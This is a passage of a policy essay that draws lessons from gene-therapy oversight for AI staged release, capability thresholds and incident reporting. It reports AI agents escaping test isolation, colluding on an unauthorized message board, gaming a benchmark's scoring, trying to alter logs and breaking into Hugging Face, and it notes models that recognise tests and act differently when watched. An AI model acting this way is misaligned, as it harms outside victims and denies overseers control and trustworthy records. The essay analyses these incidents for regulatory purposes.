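This advantage does not last long. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon reached a similar level in the AI Security Institute's cyber tests. The institute also found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. It cautions that open models may not match the latest jumps as quickly. According to The Decoder, it regards the gap as time for defenders to prepare. A regulator should therefore judge a period of limited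 access by what the early users accomplish, such as how many serious flaws they fix, and not by a lack of complaints, which is to be expected from users the developer chose for their trustworthiness.

### Capability thresholds

Developers decide how cautiously to release a model partly by using the capability thresholds in their own safety frameworks. Each threshold describes a dangerous ability, and the framework states which safeguards the company will have in place once a model reaches that threshold. Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI all have such frameworks.

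A model meets OpenAI's highest cyber threshold, "Critical", if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and write working attacks on them. It also meets the threshold if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached this level, and it expanded its testing of safeguards as a result. Anthropic had reasoned similarly in May 2025, when it applied stronger protections against biological and chemical weapons to Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model needed them.

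This is a sensible way to handle doubt. If a company held back a model only if it had proof the model was dangerous, any weakness in its tests would make release more likely.

The safeguards can fail. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of the time when testers tried to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also monitors accounts and places tighter limits on those it considers risky. But the calculation shows why the refusal rate for single requests is a poor measure of how well the safeguards would stop a persistent attacker.

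Reaching a capability threshold usually leads to more safeguards, whereas Penn's stopping rule required a halt. The developer writes the threshold, decides whether the model has reached it and can revise it later. Penn's researchers also wrote their own rule, but they had submitted it to the FDA, which could hold them to it. An AI law could create the same accountability by requiring developers to file their thresholds before testing a model and to get a regulator's agreement before loosening them.

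### A sudden jump between versions

On December 1, 2026, the AI Security Institute reported how three OpenAI models performed on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that specialists had reviewed the network's security design and that nobody had deliberately planted a way in, so a model had to find its own route.

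GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it finished, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). An unrelated technical fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth attempt. Twelve successes out of 12 imply a true success rate of at least 78 percent under the same conditions. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50.

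Those conditions favored the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and no security team was defending the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave the model a head start. The test therefore measured what the models could do without safeguards, not what a customer could do with the public version. AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the institute still considers the result support for OpenAI's Critical rating of both models.

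*OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that the institute had expected the network to hold out "for a lot longer." The institute had already cut its estimate of the doubling time for models' cyber abilities from 8 months to 4.7, and newer models then exceeded that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

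A test on a single network can exaggerate the improvement between models, because a model that is slightly too weak will fail every time and a slightly stronger one may always succeed. A second set of tests, graded by difficulty, gives a fuller picture. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate rose from 14 percent for Sol to 63 percent for Astra on easy tasks, and from 17 to 39 percent on hard ones. Neither model solved any of the most difficult tasks. The improvement is large, but less abrupt than a single-network test can make it appear. For the owner of a network, though, the all-or-nothing result may matter more.

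Penn's researchers knew they were tripling the dose, although they misjudged what that would do. An AI developer doesn't know how much a new model will differ from the last until it has trained and tested it. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 widely in July 2026 and Astra in September, so outsiders had at most two months of experience with the older model before the new one came out. A clean record with one version should therefore not shorten the tests for the next. CAP-002 supports the same conclusion, since long experience with older AAVs did not reveal what a redesigned one would do.

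### A laboratory trial with novices

The institute measured what models can do on their own, not whether they make a person more dangerous. The best way to test that is to compare people who have the model with people who do not. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) did this in a real laboratory.

The study recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. Both groups could search the internet, but only one could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025, with their safety filters off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble building an adeno-associated virus (AAV) from its genetic sequence, and they had to work out for themselves which materials and methods to use.

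The main measure was whether someone completed the three central tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) and 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent) did so, a difference that could easily be chance. On growing cells alone, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded compared with 55.3 percent of the others, a difference just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further through each task. When the researchers combined all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

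The chat records help explain the weak effect. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials for assembly, and novices could not always spot the mistakes. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

AI may still give novices dangerous help despite this result. The researchers had expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish the central tasks. So few participants finished them that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Penn's small groups had a similar problem, because an experiment with few events cannot rule out a large effect.

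The results also became outdated quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model during the eight weeks, and the researchers added both to the study. By the time it appeared in February 2026, developers had released newer models. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, partly because later tools make fewer errors with genetic sequences and people are getting better at using them.

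Even so, this kind of trial should be part of staged release. It tests for misuse without giving the model to anyone who intends harm, and its control group shows how much the model helps beyond an internet search. A regulator could ask developers to fund one every year, using the strongest models available and enough participants or easier milestones to produce a clear result. The trial would be too slow to guide every release decision, but it could show whether the faster tests that developers rely on predict what people can do with the model.

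### Where the comparison with dose escalation fails

Dose escalation works when harm stays with the person who takes the dose and rises with the amount. Some AI harms are like this. If a chatbot worsens depression in a small share of its users, ten times as many users will mean roughly ten times the harm, so starting with few users limits the damage.

If a model could help someone cause an epidemic, one person with the intent and gaps in knowledge that the model can fill could be enough, and the victims might never have used the model. Cutting the number of early users from 10,000 to 1,000 reduces the chance that such a person is among them, but not the harm they could do. Choosing users carefully and securing their accounts both matter more than limiting their number. Account security matters because someone who steals an account does not need to pass the developer's checks.

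AI models may also behave differently when tested because, unlike a virus, they can sometimes tell a trial from ordinary use. When the AI Security Institute put an agent into a closed test environment in 2026, the agent identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its human operators was. Such a model might behave well only while it believed someone was watching. The institute also found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, which can make a model look more capable than it is. Limits on computing power during tests can make a model look less capable, since the institute found that agents could solve harder tasks when given more. A threshold based on a test score therefore means little unless it also specifies the test conditions.

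Finally, an AI model can do harm before its developer releases it, whereas a gene therapy vector in a freezer injures nobody. During a routine cyber test at the institute in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations. The institute later examined why the model involved, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had attempted an attack through other people's software. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the company Hugging Face during another evaluation. Testing already exposes people to risk, so a staged-release law should begin there, with rules on what a model under test can reach and who can shut it off.

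### What 10,000 early users can show

Suppose a developer gives a new model to 10,000 people for a month and none of them suffers a particular severe harm. The upper bound on the true rate of that harm is then about 3 in 10,000. Few drug trials are large enough to establish a bound that low. But if the developer then opens the model to 200 million people, that rate would mean about 60,000 cases.

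The true rate could be much lower and still matter. If the model severely harms one user in 100,000, there is a 90 percent chance that the early group will show no such harm, yet full release would harm about 2,000 people.

The calculation also assumes the early users resemble the later ones, but developers often begin with businesses and trusted partners, who are unlikely to include many lonely teenagers. It assumes someone would notice the harm within the month, which is doubtful for a slow change in a person's mental health. And it assumes one user's outcome is independent of another's, but a trick for defeating a safeguard can spread online and work for everyone on the same day.

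An early release without incidents is almost no evidence that a model is safe from deliberate misuse. If one person in a million would use the model to attempt mass murder, the chance that 10,000 early users include such a person is about 1 percent, but 200 million users would include about 200. Adding more early users doesn't solve this, because they would reveal the harm only by causing it. Developers therefore have to get evidence about misuse by testing the model's abilities and safeguards before anyone outside has access.

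Staged release is still worth requiring for harms to ordinary users, and the same formula can help set the size of the steps. If a large group of *n* people shows no harm, the upper bound is close to 3/*n*, so the expected number of cases in a group *k* times as large is at most about 3*k*. Going straight from 10,000 users to 200 million is a 20,000-fold step, which gives the figure of 60,000. With tenfold steps, the limit is about 30 cases at each stage, provided the previous stage showed no harm. A developer that spent a week at each of 10,000, 100,000, 1 million, 10 million and 100 million users would reach 200 million after five weeks.

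Five weeks is a long delay for a product that may last only 10 to 15 months, and a week is too short for some harms to appear. A legislator could limit the requirement to new models and to updates that change specified safeguards or abilities. Before the first stage, the developer would have to state which harms it will look for, how it will find them and what result will stop it from adding users. Someone outside the company should decide whether that result has occurred, because Penn's researchers had a clear stopping rule and kept going.

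## Reporting deaths, injuries and other incidents

Treating people in stages limits harm only if someone who can stop the next stage learns of the first injuries. Penn's researchers immediately told the NIH about Gelsinger's death, as its rules required. They had been slower to report the liver reactions in earlier volunteers, and the NIH soon discovered how much other research teams had failed to report.

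### The 691 reports

After Gelsinger died, the NIH asked for safety data from every registered researcher who used an adenoviral vector. California Healthline summarized the first results on February 1, 2000. Researchers had disclosed 691 serious adverse events. They had reported only 39 of these, or 5.6 percent, on time, and the NIH had never seen the other 652.

Gene therapy did not necessarily cause the 691 events. Patterson told the Senate that a serious adverse event was any death, life-threatening event, hospital stay, lasting disability or birth defect during a trial, as well as any event that needed treatment to prevent one of these. An event counted even if the researchers expected it or the treatment had nothing to do with it. Many volunteers were gravely ill before they enrolled. Patterson said most of the events resulted from the patient's disease, other drugs such as chemotherapy,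 or known effects of the vectors, such as fever.

Henry Waxman, a Democratic congressman from California, pointed out that 38 of the 48 participants in a Houston cancer trial had died, and he accused the NIH of failing to follow up. The company behind the trial replied that the patients had end-stage cancer, California Healthline reported. The NIH said it had reviewed hundreds of reports and found no sign that gene therapy had caused these deaths. That is plausible, but a count of deaths cannot show whether the therapy was responsible without a group of similar patients who did not receive the vector.

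Vera Hassner Sharav, an advocate for research subjects, objected that many of the late reports gave no cause of death, so nobody could rule out the treatment as the cause. This uncertainty is the main reason to collect such reports in one place. A clotting problem in one dying patient looks like part of the disease, but the same problem in ten trials of similar vectors would suggest a common cause. The late reports included clotting abnormalities and serious drops in blood pressure. Nobody has shown that pooling the reports would have predicted Gelsinger's reaction, but researchers outside the government had no chance to pool them.

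### Why researchers had not told the NIH

Researchers had to report to two agencies under different rules. BIO, the industry's trade association, set out the differences in *Recombinant DNA Research*, its comments on a later NIH proposal.

| | FDA | NIH before the reforms |
|---|---|---|
| Events to report promptly | Serious, unexpected and possibly caused by the product | All serious events, whatever the cause |
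| Deadline | 15 days, or 7 days by phone or fax if fatal or life-threatening | "Immediately" |
| Definition of "serious" | Written into the regulations | Missing from the written guidelines |
| Access to the reports | Confidential | Public |

A team could therefore satisfy the FDA and still break the NIH's rule. Jay Siegel, an FDA official, told the RAC that his agency had received all the reports it required on time, according to Seachrist, who covered the meeting for the trade publication BioWorld. If Siegel was right, the agency with the power to stop trials was mostly well informed, but the public and other researchers were not.

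Penn was an exception because it reported liver results late and withheld the news that monkeys had become sick. The FDA's rules, as BIO described them in 2001, also required a report within 15 days of any animal finding that suggested a significant risk to people.

Some researchers said they thought their duty to report to the NIH had ended in 1996, when the agency moved to take away the RAC's power to approve trials. This excuse is weak because the NIH stated the duty in every approval letter. Others admitted that publicity about deaths could shake investors' confidence. Some sponsors labeled their reports "proprietary" to keep the public from seeing them. Those sponsors knew they had to file reports, so confusion about the duty cannot explain the labels.

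### Whether to report everything

The quickest repair, which did not depend on researchers, came in December 1999, when the FDA began telling the NIH every week about the adverse event reports it had received. In February 2000, the NIH announced that it would order researchers to reopen the files of more than 400 trials and report every past side effect.

In March 2000 a RAC working group led by the bioethicist Ruth Macklin proposed that researchers immediately report any event that the treatment might have caused and that was either serious or unexpected. An independent monitor, not the researcher, would judge whether the treatment might have caused the event.

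Two RAC members who worked in medical research objected. Louise Markert, a pediatrician at Duke University, saw no point in urgently reporting harms that the consent form already listed, because very sick patients have "innumerable adverse events." Estuardo Aguilar-Cordova, who directed gene therapy laboratories at Baylor College of Medicine, warned that "data isn't equivalent to information" and that the RAC lacked the staff to interpret so many reports.

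In December 2000 the NIH moved toward the objectors' position. It proposed that researchers promptly report only serious events that were unexpected and possibly associated with the product, on the FDA's schedule. Researchers would include other events in annual reports. A working group of government and outside experts would look for trends and present them to the RAC and the public.

The NIH also proposed to stop treating any of these reports as trade secrets. BIO called this unlawful and warned that investors would abandon companies with no products to sell yet. It wanted a group of only government employees to analyze the raw reports. BIO had a reasonable point about annual reports, which can contain early evidence of whether a treatment works. Its case was weaker for injury reports, because other teams might need that information before giving a similar vector to their own volunteers.

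In November 2001 the NIH adopted the narrower reporting rule, with deadlines of 15 days, or 7 if the event was fatal or life-threatening. In March 2004 the NIH and the FDA opened a public database, the Genetic Modification Clinical Research Information System (GeMCRIS). Patterson had promised its first phase by the end of 2000. Anyone could look up trials in the database, and researchers could use it to file reports electronically.

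The narrower rule made the number of reports manageable, but it depended on how "unexpected" was defined. The FDA considers an event unexpected if its nature or severity does not match the risks already described in the sponsor's own documents. A sponsor that describes a risk broadly therefore has less to report promptly. Penn, for example, had warned of liver inflammation, yet the liver reactions in the fourth dose group were the trial's best warning. A better rule would also require a prompt report when an expected harm becomes more common or more severe than the sponsor predicted.

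### Whether reporting improved

Nobody appears to have repeated the February 2000 count, so there is no later figure to compare with the 5.6 percent. Individual cases are mildly encouraging. When Jolee Mohr died in the arthritis trial in July 2007, the FDA halted the trial and the RAC examined her case in public that September. But a prompt response to a widely publicized death is weak evidence that researchers had started reporting the kinds of less dramatic events they had failed to report in the 1990s.

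When the NIH ended the RAC's review of trials in 2019, it also stopped requiring researchers to send it safety reports. Researchers still report to the FDA in confidence, but the public lost its means of seeing injuries as they happened.

### The death in Shanghai

On March 24, 2025, doctors at Xinhua Hospital in Shanghai infused a gene-editing treatment into the spinal fluid of a six-year-old girl, who died seven days later. She had a fairly mild form of Snijders Blok-Campeau syndrome, a rare disorder that slows development. Zilong Qiu, a neuroscientist at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, had led development of the treatment, which used AAVs to carry an editing tool into her brain cells.

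The hospital's ethics committee met on April 2 and concluded that the treatment had caused thrombotic microangiopathy, a condition in which clots damage small blood vessels. The committee called for an end to the study, so the first step in reporting had worked within two days.

Almost nobody else found out about the death, even after district health officials fined the hospital about 20,000 yuan in September 2025. In February 2026 Nature published the team's animal experiments without mentioning the death. In July 2026 the public register ClinicalTrials.gov still listed the trial as recruiting, according to *一个6岁女孩的悲剧，和一篇删掉了她的《自然》论文* (2026), by the Chinese science outlet Guokr.

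The parents complained to Nature, and an editor referred their ethical concerns to the university, which decided in April to take no action against Qiu. The parents then went to reporters. Borrell's *A couple paid more than $800,000 for a gene-editing therapy*, an investigation by Science and Retraction Watch, made the death public in July, almost 16 months after it happened. Within a week, Nature had attached a warning to the paper and the university had opened an inquiry, Retraction Watch reported. Nature's deputy editor said that the submitted manuscript had described only animal experiments and that nobody had told the journal about a planned human trial.

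On November 13 a Shanghai government task force published its findings, which appear in full in CCTV News' *6岁女童基因编辑后死亡，官方通报处置结果* (2026):

- Qiu's team did not promptly give the doctor in charge of the trial the results of a safety test in monkeys, so nobody acted on its warning signs.
- The Nature paper omitted both the monkey results and the girl's death. The task force found no fabricated data but did find other breaches of academic standards.
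- The ethics committee had asked for more safety evidence, then approved the trial without receiving it.
- The consent form listed serious complications but did not emphasize that the girl could die.
- Her family had paid 5.34 million yuan toward the research, and staff had accepted money and gifts worth about 1.06 million yuan more.

Chinese authorities dismissed Qiu and Yang, a Xinhua Hospital researcher on his team, and barred both from government research programs for five years. Other staff lost their posts or received lesser penalties.

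The monkey results resemble the Penn case more closely than the death does. Guokr reports that all four treated monkeys had moderate to severe liver damage and that the laboratory finished its report on February 17, more than a month before the infusion. The laboratory had documented the danger in time, but the doctor responsible for the girl did not receive the information promptly. Rules that cover only injuries to people would not apply to this failure.

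A database like GeMCRIS would have helped only if it had covered the trial, which took place in China without approval from the national drug regulator. The Straits Times' *China fires researchers after child dies in gene-editing trial* (2026) explains that doctors at major Chinese hospitals can test some new therapies after a local review. Two more deaths in Chinese trials have since become public. China tightened its rules in May 2026 by limiting such trials to top hospitals and raising penalties.

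Six months after the girl in Shanghai died, an American team gave CAP-002 to another young child. Knowing about the first death might not have changed the team's decision, because the vector, the route and the fatal reaction were all different. But because the first death was kept secret, the team could not weigh the evidence itself. An ethics committee that blames a death on a treatment should have to post that conclusion in the trial's public register within days, without waiting for the researchers.

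### What AI developers have to report

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, was the first American law to require reports about frontier models. New York amended its RAISE Act to bring most of the wording into line with California's law, and the act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois has also enacted a law that covers incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The EU AI Act's reporting duty for the most capable general-purpose models began in August 2025, and a voluntary code of practice sets the deadlines.

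| | California | New York, from January 2027 | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" |
| Main triggers | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer by a model | Largely the same as California's | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights law |
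| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |

California counts a harm as catastrophic if a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve one of several specified dangers, such as help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human supervision.

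The European code gives developers 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. Developers should then send updates and a final report, which is sensible because they rarely understand an incident fully in its first week.

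### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well experimental models could attack computer systems. It ran the models as agents, which use software tools and work with little human direction, and tried to isolate each one from the internet and the other agents. The agents got around these controls, broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems, and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

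Between July 7 and July 13, about 1,200 agents used a message board that OpenAI had not authorized, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). Within four hours, the agents had developed a way to cheat on every task in ExploitGym, the test they were taking. They then worked together for days to make the scoring software accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs. METR investigated the incident with help from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

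About 700 agents took part in the roughly two-and-a-half-day attack on Hugging Face, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were seeking the answers to the test and found that they had reached five customers' datasets.

This was a serious loss of control, but California officials said it fell below SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Three of the law's four triggers clearly did not apply, because the agents injured nobody and the damage was far from catastrophic.

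The fourth trigger is harder to rule out. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behavior, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agents evaded controls and tried to alter logs during a test of hacking, not of deception. A developer could still argue that the episode did not materially raise the risk of a catastrophe, and the law does not explain how to measure such an increase.

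New York's law was not yet in force. It would have shortened the deadline, but its amended triggers are so close to California's that the result would probably have been the same. The version the legislature first passed fits the break-in much better, because it also covered models that acted without a user's request, if this showed an increased risk of critical harm.

The European rules come closest to covering the attack, because OpenAI has signed the code, which sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. But both coverage and enforcement are uncertain. The AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, although the code expects developers to manage serious risks during development too. The Commission also could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2, 2026, a few weeks after the attack.

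If all three sets of rules had applied and OpenAI recognized the attack on July 13, reports would have been due to New York by July 16, the AI Office by July 18 and California by July 28. OpenAI published a detailed account on August 26. An attack that lasts two and a half days can end before even the shortest of these deadlines, so a developer should warn the victim immediately and report to the government afterwards.

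State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, blamed the gap on Governor Gavin Newsom's 2024 veto of Wiener's broader bill, SB 1047. SB 1047 would have required reports within 72 hours when a model's unrequested behavior demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California in August to strengthen it.

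### California's lawsuit

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's general laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. Xinhua reports that the state accuses OpenAI of ignoring warning signs, monitoring its tests poorly and misleading the public about safety. The state called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). No court has ruled on these claims.

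The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, though it had publicly disclosed only 27. The reporting gap the NIH found in 2000 arose because gene therapy researchers had broken a clear rule, whereas OpenAI may not have had to report most of its incidents to anyone. Bonta's office had subpoenaed the company on September 30. If the complaint is accurate, an investigation with legal force produced far more information than a year of transparency rules.

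The state wants a court order to change OpenAI's practices and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If the court counted only the 53 or so undisclosed incidents, the penalties would total about $265,000, but it could count violations in other ways and reach a much larger figure. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation. A lawsuit can punish a company for what it hid, but it is too slow to replace a report, because other developers need to know within days how the agents escaped.

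### Cruise's missing account

Some companies report an accident promptly but leave out the most important part. On October 2, 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car struck her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

Cruise contacted regulators the next day. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said the company had shown it a video that ended when the car first stopped. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole recording. Lawyers Cruise hired to investigate found that employees had tried to play the full video in meetings, but poor internet connections had interrupted it, and the employees had not mentioned the dragging aloud. They had planned to rely on the video instead of describing what happened.

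The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. In 2024 Cruise admitted that its written report to federal safety officials was false because it omitted the dragging, and the company paid a $500,000 criminal fine.

The omission mattered because it concealed what the car had done wrong. A human driver caused the first collision, but the car's software then moved the car while a woman was underneath it. An AI incident report could have the same defect if it described what a model did to its victims but left out how it had evaded the developer's controls. Regulators should ask for the original logs as well as a summary. They should also require developers to keep copies where a model cannot alter them, since the agents tried to tamper with logs in July.

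### Near misses and missing denominators

Gene therapy researchers reported harm to people and, at least under the FDA's rules, danger signs in animals. The reporting rules in American AI laws mainly cover actual death, injury or catastrophe, so they leave out many near misses, in which a model does something dangerous but chance or a safeguard prevents serious harm. Near misses are more common than disasters and easier for companies to discuss, so they are the best incidents to learn from. METR documented dozens of incidents across the major developers, according to The Decoder, and has urged companies to log them systematically and investigate the worst.

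Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report unsafe events confidentially to NASA, which cannot punish them. The aviation regulator generally waives its penalties for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. AI regulators could offer developers similar leniency for near misses they report promptly, but not for incidents they conceal or for serious harm.

A count of incidents means little without the number of people or test runs it came from. The NIH could at least compare its 691 events with the size of the trials, since the RAC's review of adenoviruses covered more than 70 trials and 1,200 people. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many test runs produced its 80 losses of control. The rate would be 0.8 percent if there were 10,000 runs, but 0.0008 percent if there were 10 million. Developers should have to report the number of agent runs, how long they lasted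 and what access the agents had.

Even incident rates can mislead, because a company that monitors its agents closely will find more incidents than a careless one. Publishing a ranking by incident rate would therefore reward companies for not looking. Regulators can reduce this problem by asking how each developer detects incidents and having outsiders check a random sample of its logs.

Broader triggers would bring back the problem Aguilar-Cordova described, because a small office could not analyze every time an agent tried something forbidden. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of SB 53, lists how to triage incident information among the choices California must make now. The NIH's compromise suggests one answer. Developers could report an incident within days if a model got past a safeguard and reached outside systems, harmed someone or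 deceived the people supervising it. They could report counts of lesser events every three months.

But legislators should not copy the exemption for expected events. Developers publish long reports on how their models misbehave, and a company could make almost any later incident "expected" by listing that kind of incident in its report.

### People who report and information that must stay secret

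SB 53 bars developers from punishing employees who warn officials or managers about catastrophic risks or violations of the law, but it covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed a problem might not qualify, and an outside contractor would not. Late amendments narrowed this protection, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). A general California law protects other employees who report what they reasonably believe to be illegal, but it may not help someone who reveals a dangerous incident that no law required the company to disclose.

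Protection should also extend beyond employees. The Shanghai death became public because the girl's parents took documents to reporters. SB 53 does require the Office of Emergency Services to accept reports from the public, which would let a victim such as Hugging Face report an incident without waiting for the developer.

Secrecy has a stronger justification in AI than it had in gene therapy, because describing how an AI agent broke into a network may help the next attacker, a risk that descriptions of patient deaths did not carry. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests. From 2027 the state will publish an annual summary that combines the reports and removes the companies' names. That protects secrets but leaves out important information, since readers could not tell whether 80 incidents happened at one company or at ten.

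Delaying the technical details would be better than hiding the event. A developer could send a full report to the regulator and any victim at once, then publish a short notice that names the model and the type of failure. It could publish the method once the victims had repaired the weakness. Security researchers already do this, often giving a software maker about 90 days before they publish a flaw. A fixed publication date is important because officials can also keep quiet for too long. District health officials in Shanghai fined the hospital ten months before the public learned why.

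### How well the medical model fits

Incident reporting has fewer prerequisites than consent or approval. It does not require anyone to identify the people at risk beforehand, and a warning can still help people who could never have refused the risk. It can also work for a product that keeps changing, provided each report records the exact version of the model, its safeguards and the tools it could use.

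Some AI harms are much easier to trace to their cause than others. When an agent attacks a company, logs may record every step. Harm to a chatbot's users is much harder to trace, as the lawsuits over suicides show, so mandatory reports will work best for agents and cyberattacks. Gene therapy researchers had already learned from delayed harms such as tumors that they could not rely on someone noticing an injury during the trial.

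Reports are also more useful when someone can still limit the damage, as a developer can when it runs the model on its own computers. Even with an open-weight model, a warning gives potential victims time to defend themselves.

The weakest part of AI incident reporting is the authority to act on a report. The FDA could halt a trial on the basis of a single report, and California's motor vehicle department could take Cruise's cars off the road. The state's Office of Emergency Services can receive a report about a frontier model but has no power under SB 53 to suspend it. It would have to rely on the developer, a lawsuit by the attorney general or a federal government whose own powers are unsettled. The investigators in the Hugging Face case also depended on cooperation. According to METR's report, reposted by beSpacific (2026), three people worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. FDA inspectors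 spent seven weeks examining Penn's records, and Penn could not turn them away. A legislature could give a public investigator the same right of entry after any incident above a set severity, and let the office that receives the reports order a temporary pause during the investigation.

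## Long-term monitoring and the power to halt

A reporting deadline helps only after someone notices the harm. Some of gene therapy's worst injuries appeared years after treatment, in children whose doctors thought they had cured them. Regulators then had to decide whose treatment to stop while no one yet knew how large the danger was.

### Leukemia in children who had been cured

Boys with X-linked severe combined immunodeficiency (SCID-X1) are born without working T cells, white blood cells that fight infection, and usually die in infancy if untreated. A bone marrow transplant from a matched sibling works well, but most have no matched sibling. In the late 1990s, roughly a quarter of children who received a transplant from a partly matched donor died afterward.

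In 1999 Alain Fischer and Marina Cavazzana-Calvo began treating such infants at the Necker Hospital in Paris. They removed some of each child's bone marrow, used a retrovirus to add a working copy of the faulty gene to the blood-forming cells, and returned the cells to the child. An adenovirus leaves its genes loose inside the cell, but a retrovirus splices them into the cell's chromosomes, so every descendant of that cell inherits them and one treatment could last a lifetime. Nine of the first ten children developed working immune systems. A London team at Great Ormond Street Hospital treated ten more boys from 2001, also with good results.

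In 2002, one of the French boys developed leukemia about two and a half years after his treatment, and a second fell ill before the end of the year. By 2008 doctors had found leukemia in 5 of the 20 children, four French and one British. The illnesses began between two and almost six years after treatment. One French boy died, and chemotherapy put the other four children into remission.

The retrovirus had inserted itself at different places in different cells. In four of the five children, it had landed near LMO2, a gene that helps immature blood cells multiply and is normally switched off in mature T cells. The virus carried a strong genetic switch to turn on the new gene, and this switch also turned on LMO2. The cell could then keep dividing until further mutations made it cancerous.

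Researchers had known that insertion could in principle cause cancer, but they thought the risk was remote because earlier patients had received retroviral vectors without developing it. But in most of those patients, few of the altered cells survived. In the boys with SCID-X1, the corrected cells multiplied far better than the faulty ones, which made the treatment work but probably also raised the risk of cancer.

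After the first case, the FDA stopped three similar American trials. After the second, in January 2003, it put on hold 27 trials for various diseases that used retroviruses to alter blood-forming cells. The RAC and the FDA's own advisers met the following month and concluded that doctors should offer gene therapy for SCID-X1 only when a transplant had failed or the child had no suitable donor. The FDA then let trials resume case by case.

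British regulators let the London team continue treating children who had no good alternative. One of the team's ten patients later developed leukemia, but all ten were alive several years after treatment. The regulators of both trials were right not to ban the therapy outright. Leukemia killed one of the 20 boys in the two trials, and for many of them the realistic alternative was a transplant with a much higher death rate.

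Scientists then redesigned the virus to remove the switch that had turned on LMO2. In 2014 an international team reported on nine boys treated with the new version. Eight were alive after one to three years, the ninth had died of an infection he had before treatment, and none had leukemia. These results were encouraging, but one of the original leukemias had taken almost six years to appear. Other teams moved to lentiviruses, a related family that tends to insert its genes in less dangerous places.

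The redesigned vectors have not removed the risk of cancer. In 2022 the FDA approved Skysona, a treatment for a fatal brain disease in boys that uses a lentivirus. By 2024 doctors had found blood cancers in 7 of the 67 boys in its trials. In 2025 the FDA restricted Skysona to boys without a matched donor, nearly the same limit its advisers had recommended for SCID-X1 in 2003.

### Fifteen years of follow-up

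In 2006 the FDA advised researchers who used vectors that insert themselves into chromosomes to monitor patients for 15 years for delayed harm. For the first five years, a doctor should examine each patient at least once a year. For the next ten, the researchers can telephone or send a questionnaire. They should also test the patient's blood for cells that carry the vector. If more than about 1 percent of the cells tested carry it, they should check whether too many of those descend from a single altered cell, which can be an early sign of cancer.

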